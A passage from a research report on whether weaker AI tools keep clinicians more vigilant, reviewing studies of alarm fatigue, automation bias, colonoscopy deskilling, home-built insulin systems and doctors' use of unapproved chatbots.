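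Staff would have had to check about 150 patients a week to reach those four. At ten minutes each, that is more than 25 hours of work. If they ignored half of the alarms at random, they would save about 13 hours and lose the chance to help two of the four.

The real losses could be worse, because staff don't ignore alarms at random. They are most likely to dismiss an alarm about a patient who doesn't seem to have sepsis. Often they will be right, but patients whose sepsis the staff haven't noticed need the program most, and a useful alarm about one of them looks just like a false one to a busy nurse.

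Responding to every alarm can also cause harm. Edelson and colleagues warn that false alarms may take nurses and intensive care beds away from patients who need them more. When a detector misses many cases, the lack of an alarm may reassure staff about a patient who is getting worse. Counting alarms doesn't reveal these harms, so a hospital has to track what happens to both flagged and unflagged patients to find them.

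Hospitals can make the alarms less disruptive, as Penda Health did by relaxing a threshold. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks repeat alarms about the same patient for eight hours. It greatly reduced the number of alarms, but most of the rest were still false. They also suggest having a bedside nurse, or the team at a meeting, sort the real alarms from the false ones, which takes staff time.

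It is still unclear how much these warnings help patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether Epic's new sepsis model saves lives. Fewer high-risk patients died at hospitals that introduced an earlier version of eCART, and at hospitals in the Kaiser Permanente health system that introduced a similar program, but other changes in care could explain some of the improvement. A systematic review found only one trial that randomly assigned individual patients to care with or without an early warning score, and the score made no significant difference to how many went to intensive care.

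## Do people check a weaker tool more carefully?

Hospital staff stop responding to a warning system that is wrong too often, but people can also grow careless with a tool that is nearly always right. If people check a weaker model's work more closely, they might catch enough of its extra mistakes to end up with fewer errors than they would with a stronger model. This is the best argument for choosing a weaker model when misuse isn't a concern.

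Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor catches 70% of its mistakes, so errors remain in 3% of cases. A strong model is wrong in only 3% of cases, but the doctor checks it less carefully and catches 30% of its mistakes. Errors then remain in 2.1% of cases, so the strong model is still safer. If the strong model were wrong in 5% of cases, errors would remain in 3.5% and the weak model would be safer.

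Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the weaker and the stronger model, and d₁ and d₂ the shares of their errors that people catch. The weaker model leaves fewer errors if

e₁ / e₂ < (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁).

With the catch rates above, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The weaker model therefore keeps its advantage as long as it makes fewer than about 2.3 times as many mistakes as the stronger one.

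But people who check carefully also overrule some correct answers. Suppose the doctor overrules 2% of the weak model's correct answers and 0.5% of the strong model's.

| Model | Wrong before review | Errors the doctor misses | Right answers the doctor spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Strong | 3% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Less strong | 5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

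The weak model now does worse than both others, so even a small difference in how often people overrule correct answers can reverse the result.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested the idea on professional recruiters in the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his theory, a worker checks a recommendation only if the chance that it is wrong is high enough to justify the effort. If that threshold is 10%, a worker won't check a machine with a 5% chance of error, so its mistakes go uncorrected. The same worker will check a weaker machine with a 20% chance of error and get every decision right, assuming that a worker who checks is never wrong. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption for simplicity and argues that the basic tension remains without it.

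In the experiment, 181 recruiters each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a programming job, judging only their mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which applicants were good at mathematics. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted. The table's figures for recruiters adjust for differences between recruiters.

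| AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent more time on its recommendations, but they didn't open significantly more of the applicants' details. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. They were one percentage point more accurate than the group with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua puts more weight on a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. On that score, the group with the weaker AI averaged about 7.4 and the group with the stronger one about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

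The extra care seemed to help only people who knew the job well. Among experienced recruiters, the weaker AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the stronger one by 1.0. Among the other recruiters, the weaker AI raised it by 0.4 points and the stronger one by 2.5. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because checking helps only if the checker can tell a good answer from a bad one.

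Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% accurate AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who were only 74% accurate when using it. For every 100 applications, they must have overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. If they had approved every recommendation, they would have made fewer mistakes than any group except the one with the perfect AI.

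Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs differently. The stronger one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the accuracy. Collins expects the result on time and effort to replicate but doubts that the result on accuracy would. Nobody seems to have tried to replicate the experiment. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's look back at the study, still cites the 2022 working paper and adds that Dell'Acqua does not recommend simply deploying worse models.

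### Newer studies of better and worse helpers

A stronger AI could also make decisions worse even when people aren't lazy, because they may count the same evidence twice. If a doctor notices a shadow on a scan and the AI flags the same shadow, the doctor may feel twice as sure, although there is still only one piece of evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that when an AI's evidence overlaps heavily with a person's, a more capable AI can lower their combined accuracy.

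The same study compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-4o's evidence overlapped less with people's than Llama's did, so this danger was smaller with the stronger model. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it, while Llama alone did about as well as people working with it. When the researchers simulated people with better-calibrated trust in the AI, the team with GPT-4o gained about 2.6 points and the team with Llama gained almost nothing. This suggests that people used the stronger model badly, and that teaching them to use it better would help more than replacing it.

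*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the person was the stronger partner, people and AI together did better than either alone by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount. But a strong model that loses some accuracy to human review can still leave far fewer errors than a weak one that gains some, so this finding doesn't mean weaker models are safer.

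Teams can also beat both partners when the two are about equally good. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people and an AI had similar accuracy on three tasks, and the team did better than either alone on all three. People still followed the AI when it was wrong, so the team did worse than people working alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong, but these losses were smaller than the team's gains on the questions the AI got right.

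*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses' decisions while varying the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90%. Using data on how people rely on AI, the researchers estimated that nurses would accept its recommendations only about eight percentage points more often at 90% accuracy than at 50%. The predicted error rate therefore kept falling as the AI improved, from 41% to 9% for a novice with a complex task. The simulation can't prove that nurses would behave this way, but it shows that a more accurate tool leads to more errors only if people's trust rises steeply with its accuracy.

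### How often doctors accept wrong advice

Medical experiments have found very strong automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions about how suspicious each mammogram looked. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

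| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They may have looked less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists spent less time looking at a cancer when the AI had missed it. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%.

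Doctors trained to be critical of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because the score covers all six patients, the loss on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large.

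These experiments show that people miss many of a tool's mistakes, but they don't show that people miss fewer when the tool is weaker. The Pakistani trial even counts against this, because one group had, in effect, a model that was wrong half the time, and its members did not become suspicious enough to make up for it. They presumably thought they were getting ordinary ChatGPT advice, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their AI was wrong.

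Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) point out in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that doctors are also most likely to consult an AI about problems outside their own expertise. In those cases even an alert doctor may be unable to spot a mistake, so a weaker model's extra errors would reach the patient.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

People who rely on a good tool for long enough may lose the skill they need to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four clinics in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, the clinics used an AI detector on some days but not others. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4%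 of colonoscopies in the three months before the detector arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

If this decline is real, trials may overstate how much AI improves detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which the detection rate was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI than without it. But the doctors in those trials may also have been using AI on other patients and become less careful without it. If their unaided detection rate had fallen by six points, as in Poland, AI would have raised detection only about two points above their rate before they started using it.

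The Polish study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The patients differed slightly too, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

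A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI detector, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
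|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after using the AI than before. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

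Neither study compared a strong detector with a weak one. A weak detector might protect doctors' skills because they would rely on it less, but it would also find fewer polyps. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Doctors could then keep their skills and still use the strong detector for most patients.

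### Other ways to keep people checking

The most direct alternative to weakening a model is to tell people when it is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians, used the same kind of test as the trial in Pakistan, with errors planted in three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, which is about half the drop that wrong advice caused in the Pakistan trial, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The signal has to be reliable, since a green light beside a wrong answer would probably make people trust that answer more.

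General warnings seem to do less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

Another option is to show people the model's two most likely answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Accuracy at least didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong, whereas it often does when people see a single answer.

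An organisation can also ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Early evidence cited in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests this makes them less likely to accept wrong advice. But it takes longer, and people who have already made up their minds may not act on good advice, as often happened at Penda Health.

Planting test errors is the option closest to using a weaker model, because people have to stay alert for mistakes. But the organisation knows where the planted errors are and can reveal each one before it affects a patient. It can also count how many of them people catch, which gives a direct estimate of d, at least for errors like the planted ones. There seems to be no good trial of this method with AI advice. The nearest evidence is an interview in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which a user recalled that an AI had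 cited an article that didn't exist. The user said that discovering this "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. Other users in the study said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low, and a weaker model wouldn't change either condition.

### How large a gap extra checking can close

Extra checking can't plausibly make up for the largest differences between models. In Cortico's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0% of serious cases and Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9%. Doctors would have to catch 87% of Haiku's misses just to match Opus with no checking. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment got only 45.5% right when the suggestion was wrong. At that rate, doctors using Haiku would still miss 8.2% of serious cases, more than four times Opus's rate. People who knew that their tool was weak might do better than those radiologists,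 but they would need to catch almost twice as many of its errors.

Human behaviour can more easily cancel out a model's advantage when that advantage is smaller. In Dell'Acqua's study, the weaker AI made about 1.7 times as many mistakes as the stronger one, yet the two groups of recruiters were about equally accurate. This is the best evidence that human behaviour can have this effect. But the groups were similar partly because recruiters overruled so many of the stronger AI's right answers, and a firm could have avoided that by letting them overrule it less often.

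The recruiters with the weaker AI also spent about 60% more time on each application. An organisation willing to pay for that time could use it to check the stronger model instead. In the invented example, if a doctor caught 70% of the mistakes of a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, errors would remain in 1.5% of cases, half as many as with the weak model. Weakening the model to keep people alert is therefore worth considering only if the two models are close in accuracy and nothing else gets people to check.

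## Do patients and clinicians work around a weaker tool?

Human checking helps only while people keep using the tool, but they can switch it off or use something that no regulator or employer has approved. In the best-documented example, patients with type 1 diabetes who were tired of waiting for better devices wrote software to control their own insulin pumps.

### How a machine doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, a coma or death within hours. Doctors usually want patients to keep their blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70% of the day. They call the share of the day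 spent between those levels "time in range".

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, won FDA approval in September 2016. In its automatic mode, the algorithm adjusts the slow background flow of insulin every five minutes, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. Users still have to enter their meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly to be given only after the food affects glucose readings. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* therefore calls these systems "hybrid".

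The 670G had a cautious design. Schütz, Rami-Merhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Retrospective Comparison of Commercially Available Automated Insulin Delivery* that its automatic mode aimed for a standard 120 mg/dL and that users had to prick a finger two to four times a day to calibrate the sensor. Users also had to enter a blood glucose value before a meal dose. If the sensor stopped working, automatic mode stopped too, and the user had to take over.

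A high target protects patients when a sensor reads too high. Suppose the reading is 20% above the patient's real blood sugar. An algorithm that aims for 120 will then hold the real level at 100, which is safe. One that aims for 87, the lowest setting on a newer system, will hold it at about 72, and a little exercise could push it dangerously low. The high target protects against an error of commission (an overdose), but it leads to an error of omission by leaving the patient's blood sugar higher than it needs to be.

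The cautious 670G did help its users. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a three-month study in which time in range rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents, with no severe lows. It also describes a direct comparison with Medtronic's next system, which let users adjust the target and automatically gave extra doses when blood sugar was high. Adolescents and young adults spent more time in range with the newer system and about the same time too low, and they had fewer alerts. At least for them, some of the 670G's caution seems to have added no safety.

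### Who switched off automatic mode

Many users gave up automatic mode within a year. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. In Colorado, Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 children and young adults for six months, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019). A conference abstract by Berget gives a 12-month figure for what appears to be the same group. The table shows the share who had stopped using automatic mode.

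| Users | By 3 months | By 6 months | By 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults aged 9 to 61 | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| Children and young adults in Colorado | 11% | 30% | 49% |

Other studies found a smaller problem. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly one-fifth of first-time users in Boston stopped. In an American study of 276 users, described by the limbic, adults aged 26 to 49 used automatic mode 79% of the time and people aged 60 or over used it 85% of the time. Both figures held steady for a year, while use by children and young adults fell.

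Lal and colleagues recorded why 26 people had stopped using automatic mode. Sixteen blamed problems with the sensor, three couldn't get supplies, three feared low blood sugar, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sport. None of the listed reasons was that the algorithm controlled blood sugar too loosely. Alarms and calibration were a major complaint, so some of the features meant to keep automatic mode safe probably led people to stop using it.

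Of the 28 young people in Colorado who had stopped using their system by six months, 21 had also stopped wearing the sensor. At most seven of the 28 could have switched to a system they built themselves, because those systems also need a sensor.

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* cites early studies of a first-generation system in which patients with worse blood sugar control beforehand used the algorithm less, although they had more to gain from it. If high-risk users are also the first to leave, the break-even share can be far lower than the averages suggest.

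Later designs seem to have kept more people using automatic mode. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that over 100,000 users of Medtronic's newer 780G spent 90% of the time in that mode, whereas the young people in Colorado were using it only 51% of the time after six months. The two groups differ in age and country, but *Closed-loop systems* also describes the 780G as much easier to use.

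### The systems that patients built

Patients started building automated insulin systems before they could buy them. The OpenAPS project released its design in 2015, the same year that Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others developed Loop, an iPhone app. Loop predicts the user's blood sugar from recent readings, the insulin already delivered and the meals the user enters (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*). It then adjusts the pump to bring the prediction closer to the user's chosen target.

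Loop at first worked only with certain Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, so patients relied on a security weakness to get automation. Up to 9,000 people were using Loop by February 2020, judging by orders for the small radio device that passes messages between the phone and the pump.

Lum and colleagues followed 558 Americans who began using Loop in 2019 and sent them weekly messages asking about problems. Average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, a gain of about an hour and a half a day. Nobody had a confirmed case of ketoacidosis.

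Severe lows, in which people were too impaired to treat themselves, apparently became much rarer. Participants recalled 247 from the three months before the study, a rate of 181 per 100 people per year. During the study the researchers confirmed 51, a rate of 18.7, and attributed one to Loop. But they had not checked the earlier events in the same way, and some people may have tried Loop after a bad spell that would have ended anyway. The rate during the study was also higher than in trials of commercial systems, although some of those trials excluded people who had recently had a severe low.

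These patients were unusually well-placed. Their average blood sugar control was already good, and 70% of those who gave their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. Between 3% and 14% stopped using Loop within six months, which looks far better than the 670G's record. But about 220 other people enrolled and supplied little or no data, and some of them may have quit almost immediately.

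Enthusiasts choose these systems for themselves, a problem the CREATE trial addressed by assigning patients at random. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 44 patients to a system based on open-source software and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day.

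Neither group had a severe low or ketoacidosis. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only about 20 years of use. Even with no severe lows in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 100 people per year.

The trial also suggests that people don't have to be good with computers to benefit. Martin de Bock, one of the investigators, said that participants who called themselves technophobic had used the system very effectively (Healio, *DIY artificial pancreas increases time in range vs. pump therapy*, 2022). He credited good education and support, which a patient following instructions from the internet may not get.

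### Home-made systems against approved ones

CREATE shows that open-source software was much better than no automation, but not that patients were right to prefer it to the 670G. Schütz and colleagues compared the two in Austria, where the 670G was the only commercial system when they selected participants. They analysed the records of people who had used one or the other routinely for at least three months.

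| Result | 670G (116 people) | Open-source systems (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in range | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| People with more than 70% of time in range | 62.1% | 96.4% |
| Median time at 54–69 mg/dL | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Severe lows needing another person's help | 2 | 0 |

The open-source users did better on most measures, though they spent slightly more time with blood sugar a little too low. Schütz and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and they note that people who build their own systems are a highly selected group who probably have more technical skill and education. The study also left out anyone who had given up on their system. One of the severe lows in the 670G group happened to a teenager who was not in automatic mode because his sensor wasn't working. Returning control to a person may be the cautious design, but it is safer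 only if that person can manage without the automation.

Even if the software accounted for the whole difference, it would have done little for the young people in Colorado who gave up on the 670G. If the 21 who stopped wearing the sensor each lost the seven points of time in range that adolescents had gained in the 670G's early study, and the other seven all moved to an open-source system and gained eight points, the 28 would still have lost about three points on average. The break-even formula has a single figure, O, for harm on the outside option, but most of these people left for something worse, and a few may have left for something better.

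The open-source advantage mostly disappears against a newer commercial system. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 young people in Canada who used open-source systems with 55 who used one made by Tandem. The two groups' time in range did not differ significantly at any point, and after 18 months it averaged 62.1% and 61.9%, respectively. One person in each group had a severe low. Only about a third of the participants had data at 18 months, and this study also did not assign people to systems at random.

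By then, using open-source software was no longer entirely a workaround. A clinic had built and supported the systems in the Canadian study, and American and European diabetes associations now recommend that health professionals support patients who choose open-source systems.

### The overdose and the road to approval

In May 2019, the FDA warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes devices after receiving a report of an insulin overdose that needed medical attention. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) explains that the patient had used unauthorised software to convert the signal from an authorised sensor into glucose values, and sent those values to an unauthorised dosing system. The values were repeatedly too high, so the system gave too much insulin.

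The FDA couldn't tell whether the glucose values or the dosing software was at fault. Nobody had thoroughly tested this combination of devices, whereas a manufacturer has to test an authorised system as a whole. A single report is little evidence of how often such overdoses happen, because the FDA didn't know how many people were using these combinations or how many accidents went unreported. But it shows a kind of failure that the average time in range can hide.

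The same community's software later went through the approval process. Chief executive Howard Look told T1D Exchange that Tidepool, a nonprofit founded by the father of a girl with diabetes, took over the Loop code in 2018 and brought it into its quality management system. According to Innolitics, Tidepool's application to the FDA relied on data from the observational study of Loop users. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 as a prescription app for people aged six and over, as the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) reports.

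The review took 767 days, according to the clearance record, *K203689*. Look said that the pandemic had overwhelmed the agency, so the difficulty of judging the software wasn't the only reason for the delay. Patients still had to wait for a product after clearance. Twiist, an insulin system based on Tidepool Loop, went on sale in the United States on 7 July 2025, according to diaTribe's *twiist*. It lets users set a glucose target as low as 87 mg/dL. By the time it went on sale, patients who had built Loop for themselves in 2015 had been using it for about ten years.

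Patients could have bought other improved systems in the meantime, so caution didn't keep them from better treatment for the whole ten years. Review also had benefits that home-made systems lacked. Look described strict standards for protecting the app from hackers, which matter because the software's first version depended on pumps that accepted unsecured commands.

### Was weakness the reason?

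Few of the new Loop users had tried an approved automated system, so most were not leaving one because it was too weak. Among those who answered the question, only 10% had used any automated system before, and 37 out of 547, or about 7%, had used the 670G. Most went straight from no automation to Loop, although the 670G was already on sale. Some may have heard about its limits and avoided it. Others may have wanted to keep the pump they already had, since the 670G came with its own.

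The 670G was approved only for people aged seven and over, and 67 of the 558 Loop users were younger, so their parents had no approved commercial alternative.

Cost mattered too. The FDA named it as a reason for building or buying unauthorised systems, and Hejla and colleagues list high prices among the barriers to commercial systems, along with restrictive hardware and software, regulatory hurdles and slow innovation. Cost was perhaps less important to the Loop users in this study, 94% of whom had private health insurance. Wealthy, insured patients who still built their own systems probably wanted something they couldn't buy, such as a lower target or control from a phone.

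### Doctors who use unapproved chatbots

Clinicians also work around official systems. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) describes how clinicians photographed wounds with their own phones and shared the pictures over messaging apps before hospitals had secure ways to do it. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval, is a newer form of the same habit.

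*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors, surveyed in December 2023 and January 2024, about how AI was changing their work. While sorting the answers, the researchers found that many of the tools the doctors mentioned were unapproved, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices, and they began the analysis again. In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass an assessment before clinical use, and general chatbots had not passed one.

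Petersson and colleagues found four broad purposes:

- **Clinical work.** Doctors asked for possible diagnoses, especially for rare conditions or confusing symptoms. One entered a patient's history, findings and test results after removing identifying details.
- **Administration.** One doctor used ChatGPT to turn complicated radiology reports into letters that patients could understand.
- **Research and learning.** Doctors looked for clinical knowledge and tried to keep up with new studies.
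- **Curiosity.** Several had programmed their own tools to see what AI could do.

The survey can't show how common any of this was, because it included only doctors who already used AI at work, and those interested in technology may have been more likely to respond. It also provides only weak evidence of why they chose unapproved tools, because doctors were asked what had influenced their decision to use AI, but not whether they had tried an approved product and found it inadequate. Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors were mainly making up for the absence of approved and accessible AI. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it concerns hospitals that offered too little, and provides almost no evidence of what doctors would do if a hospital replaced a strong tool with a weaker one.

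The answers are also old, since these doctors were using ChatGPT before GPT-4o came out, and later models score much higher on health tests. An unapproved tool isn't necessarily better, either. Specialised clinical tools did so well in Wu and colleagues' tests that a doctor who bypasses one for a personal chatbot may be moving to something weaker.

Rader and Brownstein, who work at Boston Children's Hospital, argue that doctors quietly go around the rules when a hospital takes too long to provide what they need, and that even well-resourced hospitals struggle to keep up with new tools. They expect shadow AI to become less attractive once approved tools meet clinical needs. This fits the diabetes evidence that people stayed in automatic mode longer once the devices were easier to use, but their commentary includes no data of its own on doctors.

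They add that speed alone could backfire, citing a data platform that the American company Palantir runs for England's health service. The service credits the platform with about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres, but roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records over about four months in 2026. A minister linked the increase in withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir's role. The example concerns patients' trust in an official system, so it can't show what would persuade doctors to give up unofficial ones. It does suggest that a hospital that rushes a chatbot into use could lose its patients' confidence even if its staff return to official tools.

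### Weakness, absence, cost and curiosity

The reason for a workaround determines what would stop it.

| Reason | Example from diabetes | Example from Swedish doctors | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved tool is too weak or too demanding | A 670G user who wants a target below 120 mg/dL | None clearly described | A better approved tool |
| There is no approved tool | Parents of a child under seven in 2019 | A doctor who wants a second opinion on a rare condition and has no approved AI to ask | Approving a suitable tool |
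| Cost or supply | A patient who can't afford an approved system | None clearly described | Lower prices or better insurance |
| Curiosity | A programmer who wants to automate their own pump | A doctor who builds a tool to see what it can do | A safe place to experiment |

Only the first reason belongs in the break-even calculation, where m is the share of users who leave because of the weakening. Suppose a hospital introduces a weaker assistant and later finds that 30% of its doctors use their own chatbots. If 25% were already doing so before the change, m is at most 5%. Counting all 30% would greatly overstate the weaker assistant's harm. To estimate m, a hospital therefore has to ask doctors about unapproved tools before it changes the approved one, and make it safe for them to answer honestly.

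### What a hospital loses when it can't see the use

Home-made insulin systems are a precedent that makes shadow AI look better than it is. A Loop user gets a new glucose reading every few minutes and can often notice a bad dose the same day. The person taking the risk is usually the one who chose the software, or that person's parent. Participants in the observational study also shared their data, which researchers used to count episodes of severe low blood sugar and which later helped the FDA evaluate the app. A doctor who asks a personal chatbot about a diagnosis, however, may never learn that the answer was wrong, and the patient bears the risk without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

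When doctors use a chatbot on their own phones instead of an approved system, the first thing the hospital loses is a record of those conversations. An approved system can log the question, the model version, the answer and what the doctor did next. If similar mistakes later harm patients, the hospital can search the log for other cases where the system gave the same advice. Without a log of the conversations on doctors' phones, it can't do that search or work out how many of the chatbot's errors its doctors catch.

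The hospital also loses control of patients' information. Removing names helps, but a rare disease combined with an age and a town may still identify someone. A hospital can negotiate how long the supplier of an approved product keeps the data and who may see it, whereas a doctor using a personal account has accepted the supplier's terms alone. The hospital may still face the legal consequences. Petersson and colleagues suggest that shadow AI persists partly because doctors see the benefits at once, while many of the risks build up slowly for the organisation.

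Workarounds damage incident reporting most, because a doctor who reports that a banned chatbot contributed to a mistake also admits to breaking the rules. Suppose doctors use a strong approved assistant in 1,000 consultations, make 20 errors and report half of them. The hospital then switches to a weaker assistant. Over the next 1,000 consultations, doctors use it in 600, make 18 errors (3%) and again report half. In the other 400 they use their own chatbots, which can't access the patient's record, and make 20 errors (5%), none of which they report. Total errors have risen from 20 to 38, but reports have fallen from ten to nine.

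A ban is unlikely to solve this. Petersson and colleagues argue that it may lead doctors who believe they are helping their patients to hide their use more, and they recommend supervised places to test new tools and clearer rules about which uses are allowed. Those rules could vary by purpose, since a chatbot that summarises published research poses less risk to a patient than one that suggests a diagnosis. A hospital could also promise not to punish staff for reporting mistakes that involved an unapproved tool, so that it learns about those mistakes.

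## Do users move to less safe products?

Some insulin pump users built their own replacements when they were unhappy with a cautious product, but this is rare. Switching to another company's product, which may have fewer safeguards, is much easier. Another chatbot is often free and takes a minute to set up, and the company that loses a user seldom learns where they went.

### Therapy chatbots with scripted replies

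In 2017, the psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot, an app that guided people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts. Its replies were scripted, so it couldn't invent dangerous advice, but it couldn't hold an open-ended conversation either. In 2021, the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression its "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company closed the app on 30 June 2025.

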